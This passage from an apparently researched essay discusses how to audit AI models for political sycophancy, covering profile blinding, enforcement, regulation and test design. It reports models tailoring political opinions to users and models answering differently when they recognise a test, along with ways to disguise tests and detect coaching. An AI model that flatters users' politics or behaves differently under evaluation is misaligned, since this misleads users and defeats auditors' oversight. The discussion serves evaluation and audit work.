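Removing the right information is difficult. The models seldom consulted a copy about these disputes on their own, and when they did, they often left out facts that the copy needed. In a related test on race and gender bias, GPT-4.1 removed explicit mentions of gender but left in gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its requests. Political cues are subtler, and replacing a phrase that signals political views, such as "illegal immigrants", might change the question.

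Blinding also takes extra computing and time, and it can make advice worse when people need different recommendations, as with the tenant and the landlord asking about a rent cap. Christian and Mazor accept that knowing about a person is sometimes fairer than not knowing.

A compromise is to hide the profile for only part of the task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems might hold back or rewrite profiles when a task calls for correction. An assistant could work out the effects of the rent cap without knowing who is asking, then use the profile to decide which effects to discuss first. None of these studies tested that arrangement on political advice.

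*Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* favors letting users choose the political perspective of an answer. Its author built a prototype that gives a neutral answer and then offers a menu of political perspectives. Users know which slant they asked for, so the tailoring doesn't mislead them. But the essay concedes that people might rarely open the menu. Its author discloses consulting income from Meta, which develops language models.

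### Who would enforce the checks

Developers are in the best position to run these checks because they control the training, the memory features and the conversation logs. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, and they can overrule their own testers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update.

Outside auditors are more independent, and they can run paired prompts without a company's permission. But they usually can't see how a memory feature summarises a user, and a developer can update the model the day after the audit. A useful audit would therefore need access to the memory system, and auditors would have to repeat it after each major update.

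Regulators could require that access, but the rules in force in 2026 are poorly suited to this problem. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires records of sponsored messages, and an ordinary chatbot answer has no sponsor. The Trump administration's guidance on "ideologically neutral" models applies to systems that federal agencies buy. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes the guidance as telling developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

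That wording could permit sycophancy. When a model learns from raters' approval to tailor its opinions, nobody intended it to. A developer could also argue that a user who mentions being conservative has prompted a conservative answer. The essay raises the concern that the guidance will encourage models to guess what users want to hear.

Developers may also tailor their models to please a government. Fortune reports that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". If officials decide which answers count as neutral, developers have a reason to tailor their models to those officials. Officials would have less discretion under a rule that a model must answer a question the same way whatever the user's party, because an auditor could test compliance without deciding which answer is right. The rule would have to allow for users who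 ask for a particular perspective.

### Tailoring to the test

A public test is one more audience that a model's answers can be tailored to. A developer can train a model on the published questions, or the model may respond differently to anything that resembles a test. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models usually identify the asker of a political questionnaire as a researcher, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

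Keeping the questions secret would make it harder to train a model to pass the test, but outsiders couldn't then check the test, which is what Anthropic published its own to allow. An auditor could publish the method and last year's questions while keeping this year's private. Comparing a model's results on the two sets would also reveal coaching. If the average gap between its answers to liberal and conservative users were 1 point on the published questions and 3 points on new ones of similar difficulty, the model would probably have learned the test.

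Training for a test isn't always cheating, however. Consistency training prepares models for paired prompts, and Irpan's group measured its benefits on questions that weren't used in training. If the improvement carries over to questions the developer has never seen, users benefit whatever the developer's motive.

The best way to test a model that recognises tests is to disguise them. Realistic requests are harder to recognise as tests than a multiple-choice questionnaire, and real conversations should be harder still. An auditor could replay volunteers' chats up to a certain point and then add a political question. Volunteers would have to share private conversations, but they may be more willing than one would expect. Jain's participants could delete anything they didn't want to share, and only six did, removing 14 messages in total.
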